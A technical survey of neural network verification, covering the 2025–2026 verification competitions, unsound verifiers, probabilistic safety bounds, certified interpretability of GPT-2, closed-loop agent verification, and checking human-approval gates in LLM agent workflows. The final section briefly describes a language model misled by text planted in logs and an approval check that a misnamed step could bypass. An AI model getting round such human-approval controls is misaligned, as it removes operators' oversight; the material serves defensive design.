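At VNN-COMP, the organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances with a total time limit, normally six hours. A wrong answer loses far more points than a correct one earns, and tools get no bonus for speed. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100 and the others receive proportional scores, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for.

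In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances and came first with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430.2) and PyRAT (1,228.4).

In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 2,278.6 points and no incorrect results. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came third and fourth.

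The 94% does not measure how much of neural network verification is solved, because it depends on which instances were included. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of small text classifiers, and without it the share falls to 91%. On the other hand, several image benchmarks leave out instances that a basic method could already prove, which lowers the share. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, settled 1,551 instances, about half as many as the winner.

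The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
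| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 images | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

### Why size does not measure difficulty

VGGNet-16, the largest network in the table, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all the VGGNet-16 properties and left 77 vision transformer instances unsettled. One reason is the size of the input region. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties let only a single pixel change, so most of the network's ReLUs probably stay on or stay off throughout the region. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 instances.

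The operations inside the network matter too. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and linear functions approximate such products poorly. The benchmark uses unusually shallow and narrow transformers, with one standard component replaced by a simpler one, to make them easier to verify. It allows each pixel value to change by only 1/255.

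Even the smallest networks can be hard to verify. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the drone stability properties. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs that can switch on or off within the region. The top two tools handled these instances, but PyRAT settled only 78% of them. An engineer therefore cannot judge from a network's parameter count whether a proof is feasible, although very large networks do run into the memory limit.

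### No formula for a pedestrian

For a robot that must stop for people, the desired property is something like "for every image x that shows a pedestrian, f(x) = pedestrian". A verifier cannot use this, because nobody has a formula for the set of images that show a pedestrian. Local robustness avoids the problem by assuming that a tiny change to the pixels never removes a pedestrian from a picture. The assumption is reasonable, but when a pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change by far more than 1/255, so the new image is outside the region the proof covers.

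Local robustness is also hard to achieve. In the traffic-sign benchmark, the networks were between 81% and 96% accurate on German road signs, but no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers in this way for another 2026 benchmark. One classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it both correct and robust on 66.0% for ε = 2/255. For ε = 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly and was provably robust on 35.5%.

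Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. The designers of ACAS Xu could write "the intruder is straight ahead and closing" as ranges of distance, angle and speed. Another benchmark checks networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. Its properties come from physics and engineering limits. For example, the power entering each node should nearly equal the power leaving it. A third covers networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some of its properties require the estimate to move in a consistent direction as a reading rises or falls. A new version of the competition's specification language, introduced in 2026, can also express properties that compare several networks or several runs of one network.

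For cameras, researchers have tried to describe the set of images indirectly. In one benchmark, a second neural network generates road scenes from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle in front. The property to be proved is that a network given the generated image estimates this distance nearly correctly. This is much closer to what a driver cares about than robustness to pixel noise, and the best tools settled 20 of 21 instances. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a vehicle in fog, for example, so someone has to validate the generator.

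MetaRoom calculates how an indoor scene would look as a camera moves. The leading tools settled 99 of its 100 instances, but the camera movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

The text classifiers in safeNLP raise a similar problem. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point. The proposers paraphrased each sentence, drew a box around the resulting points, and required the classifier to give the right answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 61% of the boxes. Some of these may not correspond to any sentence, because a box contains many points besides the paraphrases. The proofs are also limited, because they cover the small classifier but not the language model that places sentences inside or outside the box.

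Engineers who can choose the sensors can avoid much of this, as Safe-ROS did with its laser scanner, but not when the robot must treat people differently from boxes.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly greater than 0.3, so a property such as "the sum is at most 0.3" can hold in exact arithmetic but fail on a computer. Rounding also depends on the order of operations, which differs between processors. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

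The organisers therefore scored the contest twice. The tools had 62 incorrect results in total when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, and 495 when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, which turned other tools' answers of "proved" into errors. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule.

Most of the errors came from SobolBox, which samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. It had 55 incorrect results under the strict rule and 437 under the relaxed one.

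The 2026 rules require the input of a counterexample to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result against a tool that gave the opposite answer. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. PyRAT accounts for rounding in its proofs when it runs on an ordinary processor. For other tools, a wide margin helps. In the earlier example, rounding is unlikely to invalidate a proof that y ≤ 1.5, since the true maximum is 1, but y ≤ 1 has no margin.

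Verifiers also have bugs, and a false proof is hard to notice because it provides no input to run through the network. SoundnessBench tests for false proofs using networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches miss. In 2026, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result on it and NeuralSAT had eight. The competition's totals for incorrect results don't count only false proofs, because they also include answers with a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate, a new tool, had 955 incorrect results, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

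On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. The benchmark's proposers had already removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, so the benchmark would probably not expose a false proof. ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere. Its perfect score could come from a better method or from a bug, and the contest provides no way to tell which. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, in which case the engineer would need to trust only the checker.

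### Probabilities instead of proofs

When a proof is not feasible, an engineer can try to show that failures are rare. Suppose the engineer draws n inputs at random from the conditions the network will face in use, and the network handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000 and p = 0.001, that is about 5%, so the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The calculation works for a network of any size, because it only requires running the network.

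The guarantee is much weaker than a proof. A robot that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still fail up to ten times a day, and reducing the bound to one failure in a million decisions would take about three million trials without a failure. The result also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the trials, so it does not hold if someone searches for the rare input that fails or if the warehouse lighting changes.

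Some verifiers now include methods of this kind. NNV, which came fifth in 2026, can use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets error margins from a sample. Its developers say this scales better to large networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to rare unsafe outputs from language models. According to the paper, earlier methods for estimating rare behaviour do not guarantee the accuracy of their estimates. Its method is meant to provide a rigorous bound. Any such bound still depends on which prompts the model receives and how the engineer decides that an output is unsafe.

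### Proofs about language models

No one appears to have proved a useful safety property for a whole language model of the size that companies now deploy. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed only the early layers of their largest model, which has 355 million parameters. The largest model they analysed from input to output was GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Today's leading models are probably thousands of times larger. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on work towards verifying large GPT models, so this limit may rise.

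Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-2 small for a form of local robustness: whether its most likely next word stayed the same under small changes to the numbers that represent each word. For 45 of 50 prompts, they certified that this word stayed ahead of the next most likely candidates on a shortlist of 20. They could certify that it stayed ahead of the rest of the model's vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries, for 20 prompts.

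Even these results are weaker than the proofs for ACAS Xu. The method replaces the layers with a linear approximation and needs a limit on the resulting error. In these runs, Zhang and colleagues estimated that limit by sampling, then doubled the estimate as a safety margin. They describe the results as sound and found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a sample can miss the worst case. Using their looser limit, which does not depend on sampling, would make the results proofs but probably certify fewer prompts.

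The regions are also very small. The typical change is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, by Zhang and colleagues' calibration. No user could type any of the altered inputs, so the result does not cover even a one-word change to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also experimented with larger regions built from five paraphrases of a sentence, but on a much smaller model.

### Whether interpretability supplies properties to check

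Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. If it succeeded, engineers could write specifications about those parts, much as they do about the beliefs of a BDI program. Zhang and colleagues show that this is possible for attention heads, the components of a transformer that set how much weight each word gives to other words. For example, a specification could require that a head give the most weight to the same word for every input in the region.

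The weights of a head always add up to 1, which helps the proof in the same way that splitting helped with the two robots. Suppose bounds show that word 1 has a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, word 2 between 0.3 and 0.5, and word 3 between 0.2 and 0.4. From the ranges alone, words 1 and 2 could tie at 0.5. But word 1 has at least 0.5 and word 3 at least 0.2, so a total of 1 leaves at most 0.3 for word 2, and word 1 always has the largest weight.

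They applied this to two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated names. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head's strongest connection provably stayed the same in every sentence for the smallest region, and in 95% of them when the region doubled in size. The other head's strongest connection provably stayed the same in only 1.7% of the sentences, even for the smallest region. These first-layer results do not rely on the sampled error estimate. They show that two heads with the same label can differ greatly in stability, which researchers could not have learned by looking at single sentences.

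An attention head can be stable without being useful. In a tiny model with 1,218 parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that the head with more stable attention did little, while the other responded to the input as the task required. Removing the stable head made the model more resistant to attack. The gap between showing that a head attends to the repeated name and showing that the model will not mislead its user is much larger, and nobody has specified the second property in terms of heads and weights.

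Suppose a researcher finds a value inside the robot's vision network that seems to be high whenever the corridor is occupied. A verifier could treat the layer containing that value as the input and try to prove that the network never outputs "enter" while the value is high. A successful proof would guarantee how the network uses the value, but not that the value is high whenever someone is in the corridor. That depends on cameras, lighting and people, so the researcher would need real-world evidence to establish it.

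## Neural networks acting as agents over time

The proofs in the previous section cover a single decision, but a robot driving down a corridor makes many. Its network reads the state of the environment and chooses an action, which changes the state the network reads next. Engineers call this a closed loop. Small errors can add up, so a network that is nearly right at every step can still steer the robot into a wall after fifty steps.

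A verifier usually checks a closed loop by computing reachable sets. The reachable set at step k contains every state the system could be in after k steps, from any allowed starting state. If none of the sets up to step k contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for k steps.

### How errors grow with each step

Exact reachable sets are rarely practical to compute, so most verifiers compute a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. This over-approximation is sound, but the excess can grow quickly.

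Suppose a robot starts within 10 cm of a corridor's centre line, and at each step its network moves it halfway back to the centre. After one step it is within 5 cm, and after ten it is within a tenth of a millimetre. A verifier that uses plain intervals records that the offset is between −10 and 10 cm and the correction is between −5 and 5 cm, but not that the correction depends on the offset. Its bound must therefore include the impossible case of a robot that is 10 cm right of centre and moves another 5 cm to the right. The bound grows to 15 cm after one step, 22.5 cm after two and nearly 6 metres after ten, so the verifier cannot prove that the controller keeps the robot off the walls.

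The interval bound on the distance between two robots was too loose for the same reason, and linear bounds and splitting help here too. But in a closed loop the error compounds, because each step starts from the previous step's inflated set.

### Why no algorithm can always decide "eventually"

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, describe the loop with two functions:

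prot: S → Act

t: S × Act → 2^S

S is a set of states, each a list of real numbers. The function prot is the neural agent, which uses ReLU networks to map each state to an action. The function t is the environment, which takes a state and an action and returns the set of possible next states. In the simplest example, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it. When it steps in one direction, it may slip left or right instead.

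Akintunde and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether such a system eventually reaches a given condition, even with a single memoryless agent that sees the whole state and an environment where each action has only one outcome. The difficulty comes from the real numbers, whereas Dima and Ţiplea's undecidability result for strategic logic needed several agents with limited views.

The proof turns a Turing machine into a closed loop of a network and its environment. The loop stores the tape to the left of the machine's head as the digits of one number and the tape to the right as the digits of another, so the symbols 1, 2, 1 become 0.121. To read the next symbol on the right, it multiplies that number by ten and removes the leading digit. To store a symbol on the left, it adds the symbol to the other number and divides the sum by ten. ReLU networks can do this arithmetic, so the loop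 can simulate the machine step by step and reaches the state "halted" exactly when the machine halts. The environment can do the arithmetic while the network outputs a constant, or the network can do it while the environment copies the network's output, so simplifying only one of them does not make verification decidable.

The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits. A real robot's computer has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search would end eventually. But four 32-bit numbers alone have 2¹²⁸ combinations, so the search would take too long to be practical.

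### Checking a fixed number of steps

The problem becomes decidable if every formula has a time limit, as in "the robot stays safe for the next k steps". For bounded safety properties like this one, Akintunde and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, the same complexity class as proving a property of a single decision. Formulas that mix "on every run" with "on some run" can be harder to verify.

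Their method converts the question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z, between l and u, and output x. A switch δ, which is 0 or 1, records whether the ReLU is on:

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x ≤ uδ,  x ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the constraints include x ≥ z and x ≤ z, so x = z. If δ = 0, they include x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, so x = 0.

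To check k steps, the verifier writes k copies of these constraints for the network, along with constraints for the environment, and connects each step's result to the next step's input. It then adds a constraint requiring the system to reach an unsafe state. If the solver finds a solution, the values describe a run that reaches such a state. If it shows that no solution exists, the system is safe for k steps. The method is sound and complete, apart from a small numerical tolerance in the solver.

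With three outcomes per action, the number of possible paths triples at each step. The verifier can encode these outcomes as more switches in one large program, or write a separate program for each path and solve them in parallel. Separate programs were faster at proving safety on the frozen lake, while the single program was usually faster on a more realistic test with aircraft.

The aircraft test used VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below, and they should stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. The pilot may respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations. At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stays safe for all ten steps. At 22.5 feet per second, the solver found a run in which the network advises climbing every second,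 the pilot pulls up as gently as the advice allows, and the vertical gap is 97.7 feet after three seconds.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that three other tools proved the same 22.5 case safe when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. Both analyses use the same networks, so the difference in results comes entirely from the model of the pilot.

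### Agents with memory

When a robot loses sight of another robot behind a pillar, it needs to remember that the other robot is there. A recurrent network does this by passing a list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies systems of one or more such agents. A state of such a system consists of the environment's state and every agent's memory.

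Errors can also build up through a network's memory. In one small example, a network adds a quantity to its previous output at each step and replaces any negative result with zero. The quantity is never positive, so the output is always 0, but interval bounds allow it to reach 1, then 2, then 3. Hosseini and colleagues therefore compute bounds first. If the bounds prove the property, the check is finished. Otherwise, the bounds show which ReLUs must stay on or off, and removing their on/off variables from the MILP makes it easier to solve.

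This makes bounded checks much faster. On a simulated moon lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units, a 2019 method took over two hours to check five steps, and the new method took less than a minute. Compared with a 2023 method, the new one is faster by a factor of about four at ten steps (for example, 396 seconds against 1,392), though the paper describes the improvement as around an order of magnitude.

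Hosseini and colleagues also address properties without a time limit. Verifying these remains undecidable in general, so their methods sometimes return "unknown". One method searches for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state and can repeat the cycle forever. If the robot never reaches its goal before or during the cycle, the lasso disproves "eventually the robot reaches its goal". The memory must also return to its earlier value, or the robot might behave differently the next time.

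Another method looks for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is always safe. The algorithm can start with the initial states and keep adding the states they lead to until there are none left to add. It can also show that after a few steps the system is in the safe region wherever it started, and then check those first few steps separately.

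| Claim | How to prove it | How to disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | An invariant with only safe states | A finite run to an unsafe state |
| Eventually at the goal | A number of steps within which every run reaches the goal | A lasso or an invariant that never includes the goal |

One test of "always" properties used a cart that balances a pole by moving left and right. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the method proved in at most 12 seconds per property that the pole stays within a given angle forever. It took under three seconds to show that a network with one layer of 16 units fails to do this. For a network with one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks exceeded the limit of 10,000 seconds. Small changes to a network can therefore determine whether the method finds a proof in seconds or has no answer after almost three hours.

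"Eventually" properties were harder to check. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, each check of a network with 20 recurrent units took between 36 minutes and nearly two hours. Both the cart and the pendulum follow equations with sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. Unless someone bounds the error this introduces, the proofs apply only to the approximated equations.

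### From two agents to any number

In the same paper's multi-agent experiments, two or four agents must spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. The checks covered at most nine steps, and the time they took grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The properties tested only part of the task, namely whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, or keeps returning to one, and did not include avoiding collisions.

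Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) found in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* that forward reachable sets work badly for agents trained to avoid each other. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a verifier that encloses both routes in one convex shape also encloses the obstacle, so it cannot rule out a crash.

Dong and colleagues instead work backwards from the relative positions that count as a collision. They compute a set containing every relative position from which the two networks would cause a collision at the next step. If every position in this set already counts as a collision, two agents that start apart can never collide. A one-step calculation can therefore give a guarantee for all time, much as an invariant does.

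For more than two agents, the method checks every pair. Checking two agents trained to imitate an existing collision avoidance method took 11 seconds. In scaling tests with up to ten agents, each pair took 200 to 320 seconds. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a full check could take four hours on one machine, although the pairs can be checked in parallel. The method assumes simple linear motion. If it cannot prove that a pair is safe in general, the agents can still use the stored results to check their current positions in under two milliseconds.

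Checking pairs of agents is enough to rule out collisions, because every collision involves two agents. It would not be enough to prove liveness, since three robots can block one another in a circle even if any two of them would get through.

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended cutoffs to agents that contain neural networks. Every agent is a copy of one template, in which a neural network interprets the surroundings and an ordinary program chooses the action. The method applies to properties with a time limit.

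One example is a colony that needs guarding. Guarding costs an agent one point of health, and resting restores one point if another agent is on guard. If nobody is on guard, every agent loses two points. Agents start with two points, so if they all rest on the first step, the whole colony dies, whatever its size. Some properties hold only once a group is large enough, as when a swarm needs a minimum number of robots to make a formation. For these, the method looks for a group size above which the property always holds.

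This depends on a restriction similar to the one on cutoffs for symbolic agents. An agent can observe which actions occurred but not how many agents took each one. In the corridor, an agent could tell that at least one robot had entered, but not whether it was one or two.

### What the tools could verify in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" that compares tools without ranking them. One category covers neural networks that control physical systems, or plants, such as cars, pendulums and spacecraft. The plants move continuously according to differential equations. In the standard setup, the network reads the plant's state at regular intervals, often every tenth of a second, and holds its output constant in between. A verifier must therefore bound both the network's output and the plant's motion between readings.

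The four tools that took part in 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. CROWN-Reach builds on α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP. The table gives results for the three tools that followed the standard setup. Some of the 12 benchmarks include more than one network or requirement.

| Benchmark | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car in front brakes | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
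| Quadrotor | Reach a set height and stay there, within 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | Stay within limits for 1 s | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 14 min |
| Airplane | Stay within limits for 2 s | Disproved, 7 s | Disproved, 6 s | Disproved, 2 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | Proved, 7 min | Proved, 2 min | Not proved |
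| Robot navigation, robust training | The same | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | Unknown | No result listed | Unknown |

The report records failures as "unknown" and does not list timeouts. Several failures came after only a few seconds, so running the tool for longer with the same settings would not necessarily help. The tool usually fails because the over-approximation has become too large. On the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set quickly became very large.

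Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance between the spacecraft. The fastest permitted starting speed is also within 2% of the limit, which leaves little room for error. JuliaReach could prove the property when the range of starting speeds was half as wide.

Other proofs also depended on using smaller starting regions. CORA verified a cart-and-pole benchmark only after cutting the starting region to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which left less than 3% of its volume. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting region into 1,024 pieces to prove the property over the full region.

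The two navigation networks show that training can make a system easier to verify. Both have the same architecture, but the robust one was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one. It makes sense for developers who expect to need a proof to plan for it before training.

Timing assumptions can change a verification result. The immrax tool assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at intervals. It found that a network controlling a single pendulum fails its requirement, while the other three tools proved that the network meets it. Both results can be correct because they apply to different systems.

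All of these networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and none has more than 12 inputs. VNN-COMP tools have proved properties of networks with over 100 million parameters, but only for single decisions. Progress on closed loops seems to have slowed. The 2026 contest reused the 2025 benchmarks. JuliaReach became much faster on some of them, but the set of proved, disproved and unknown results hardly changed.

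### What agent logics add to neural verification

Agent logics let an engineer ask what groups of neural agents can achieve over time. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues verify such properties in a bounded version of ATL, a logic for describing what coalitions of agents can bring about. Their agents use neural networks for perception and ordinary programs to choose actions. For example, an engineer could ask whether two robots in a corridor have a joint strategy that gets both of them through within 20 steps.

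Verifying a system's behaviour over time takes much more computation when the system includes a neural network. In a symbolic model, checking whether a basic fact holds in a state is a lookup. As Kouvaros explains, with a neural component this check can require finding every output the network might produce over an infinite set of inputs, which is already an NP-complete problem. A formula over many steps contains many such checks.

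Time limits make the questions decidable, but the guarantee then covers only the steps within the limit. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 200 steps in a 20-second crossing, whereas many of the bounded experiments above stopped at ten steps. For robots that shuttle back and forth all day, the natural requirement is still □(waiting₁ → ◇passed₁), which has no time limit. An engineer can try to prove it with an invariant or settle for a bounded version.

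Beliefs are harder to carry over. Hosseini and colleagues write their formulas about the environment, and note that the formulas could trivially include the agents' memories too. But before such a formula could describe a belief, someone would have to discover what each number in the memory represents, if anything, as with the values inside a vision network.

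## Agents built from language models

A large language model has billions of parameters, far too many for the closed-loop verifiers. But it only produces text, which has no effect on the world until ordinary software acts on it. An LLM agent therefore combines an unreadable network with an orchestration layer, whose code a reviewer can read line by line.

Suppose the warehouse operator has fitted gates to the corridor, and a faulty sensor sometimes keeps them shut after the last robot has left. A language model receives the sensor logs and can output a request to reset the gates. A wrong reset could let two robots in together, so the operator wants a person to approve each reset. The orchestration layer sends the logs to the model, checks the reply for a tool request, shows any reset request to a person, and resets the gates if the person approves.

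The operator could write "Never reset a gate without approval" in the prompt, but the language model might not follow it. If the same rule is an `if` statement in the orchestration layer, it applies regardless of what text the language model produces.

A language model has no stored beliefs for a tool like AJPF to look up. But the orchestration layer can store some facts in variables, such as `approved` for whether a person has agreed, and a verifier can check those variables.

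### Whether teams of language models are multi-agent systems

Many LLM products connect several agents, for example one that plans, one that writes code and one that reviews it. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, including Wooldridge, argue that many of these systems lack features that multi-agent theory assumes.

In the theory of multi-agent systems, agents work out what others want and negotiate or compete with them. Developers usually train a language model to answer a single user, and any cooperation comes from a workflow that passes one model's output to the next. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that ensembles, which combine several independent answers, would work as well as some of these teams of models.

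The theory also assumes little about which agents will operate in an environment. In a survey of roughly 100 papers on LLM systems, however, La Malfa and colleagues found that the vast majority represented the environment as text, which largely excludes other kinds of agents. Most papers also treat the environment as deterministic, although a language model may answer the same prompt differently even with its randomness setting at zero.

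LLM agents also differ in timing. They typically take turns or work in parallel without affecting each other, while independent agents act whenever they are ready. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works from 2022 to 2025 that explicitly dealt with asynchronous agents, although one public list of papers in the field has more than 1,400 entries. LLM agents talk in ordinary English, in which "a car is coming" could be a remark, a warning or an order. For routine exchanges, La Malfa and colleagues recommend structured messages with labelled types, as in FIPA's language.

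The paper also reports the opposing view, that a central orchestrator is enough and that most practical tasks do not need an open environment. This is a good argument when the goal is to get work done. It also suits verification, because a fixed sequence of steps is much easier to check than agents that act independently. Some of the evidence is also dated, since many of the studies showing that language models misjudge what others believe are from 2023.

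The critique still helps an engineer decide which of the earlier frameworks to reuse. If an orchestrator calls three language models in turn, the system is in effect one program, so asking what a coalition of the three could enforce makes little sense. It is more useful to check whether the orchestration layer can keep the system safe whatever the models output.

If the agents run independently, the results about knowledge and coordination apply to them, because those results don't assume that agents have social abilities. An interpreted system needs only a set of possible runs and a local state for each agent, which here could be the text in its prompt and any stored memory. Two LLM agents with an unreliable connection have the same difficulty reaching common knowledge as two robots with an unreliable radio link. Frameworks that refer to an agent's explicit beliefs and intentions are much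 harder to reuse for LLM agents.

### Treating the language model as a source of arbitrary outputs

A verifier can ignore how a language model works by assuming that the model might output anything. *AgentVerify* (2026) describes this as treating the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite-state machine. An oracle is a component whose answers the verifier does not try to explain, and "non-deterministic" means that the verifier explores every answer the component could give. AJPF handled sensors the same way, by trying every combination of percepts.

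A language model can produce an unlimited number of texts, but the orchestration layer handles them in only a few ways. The gate assistant's code classifies each reply as "read a log", "request a reset" or "finish", and treats anything it cannot interpret as "finish". The verifier therefore needs only three branches for each reply.

| Step | Who chooses | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Think | Language model | "Read a log" leads back to Think and "finish" leads to Done. "Request a reset" leads to Reset if `approved` is true, and otherwise to Review |
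| Review | Person | Agreeing sets `approved` to true and leads to Reset. Refusing leads back to Think |
| Reset | Nobody | The software resets the gates and returns to Think |
| Done | Nobody | The run ends |

The variable `approved` starts as false. Four steps and two values of `approved` make eight combinations, and the system can reach six of them. A model checker confirms that

□(reset → approved)

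so the software never resets a gate before a person has agreed to a reset. But the operator wanted a separate approval for each one. If the engineer checks that property instead, the model checker returns a counterexample. The language model requests a reset, the person agrees, and the software resets the gates. The language model then requests another reset, which goes ahead without review because `approved` is still true. Adding a line that sets `approved` to false after each reset fixes this. Only four states are then reachable, and every reset has its own approval.

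Because the proof does not depend on the language model's weights, it covers a model of any size, any later replacement, and a model misled by text planted in a log. The orchestration layer prevents the violation whatever the other participants do, as the gates did for the robots.

However, the state machine has a single action called "reset", whereas the real tool might take a gate number. If the code asks the language model for the number again after the review, a person could approve a reset of gate 3 and the software could reset gate 5. An engineer can prevent this by storing the request that the person saw and running exactly that request, and can prove that the fix works by adding gate numbers to the state machine. No change to the code will guarantee that the person makes the right decision, especially if they rely on the language model's summary of the logs. The state machine must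 also include every tool that can affect the gates. If the assistant can run commands on the warehouse's computers, a proof about the reset tool may not cover all resets.

Liveness is harder to prove. The formula ◇done is false, because the language model might read logs forever. A limit of 20 replies would make the formula true, provided that the person always answers. But no limit would let the engineer prove that a stuck gate eventually gets a reset, because the verifier has to allow for a language model that always replies "finish". The operator has to test the assistant to find out whether it is useful.

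### Checking workflow graphs with Agentproof

Writing the state machine by hand takes time, and an engineer has to update it whenever the code changes. Many developers build LLM agents with frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit, in which the program declares its steps and the connections between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts a graph from these declarations. Each node has a type, such as a language model call, a tool or a person.

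The tool Agentproof runs six checks on an agent's workflow, including whether every step can lead to an exit. In one example, an email assistant drafts replies to normal-priority messages, but a developer has forgotten to connect the draft step to the send step. Testers would notice this only if they tried a normal-priority email. Agentproof finds the dead end without running the assistant and prints the path that leads to it.

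An optional check for approvals removes every human step from the graph and looks for a remaining path to a sensitive tool. On the gate assistant, it would find the path directly from Think to Reset. This alarm is useful before the repair. The check would still raise it afterward, even though `approved` is never true at Think, because the graph does not record the values of variables. Xavier and colleagues accept such false alarms in order to cover every path, and they have not measured how common they are.

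Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five workflows had structural defects, and ten had no human step. As they acknowledge, these results do not show how common such problems are in practice, because they wrote the workflows themselves and included known mistakes. The structural checks were fast, taking about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 nodes.

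A bigger weakness is that, in LangGraph programs, the tool recognises a person by looking for "human" in the name of the step. It would mistake a human review step called `sign_off` for a language model call and raise a false alarm. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous. A language model call named `humanise_text` would presumably count as a person, so the approval check could pass with nobody involved.

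Agentproof also checks rules about the order of events. Its example for software releases is

`deploy -> F approve`

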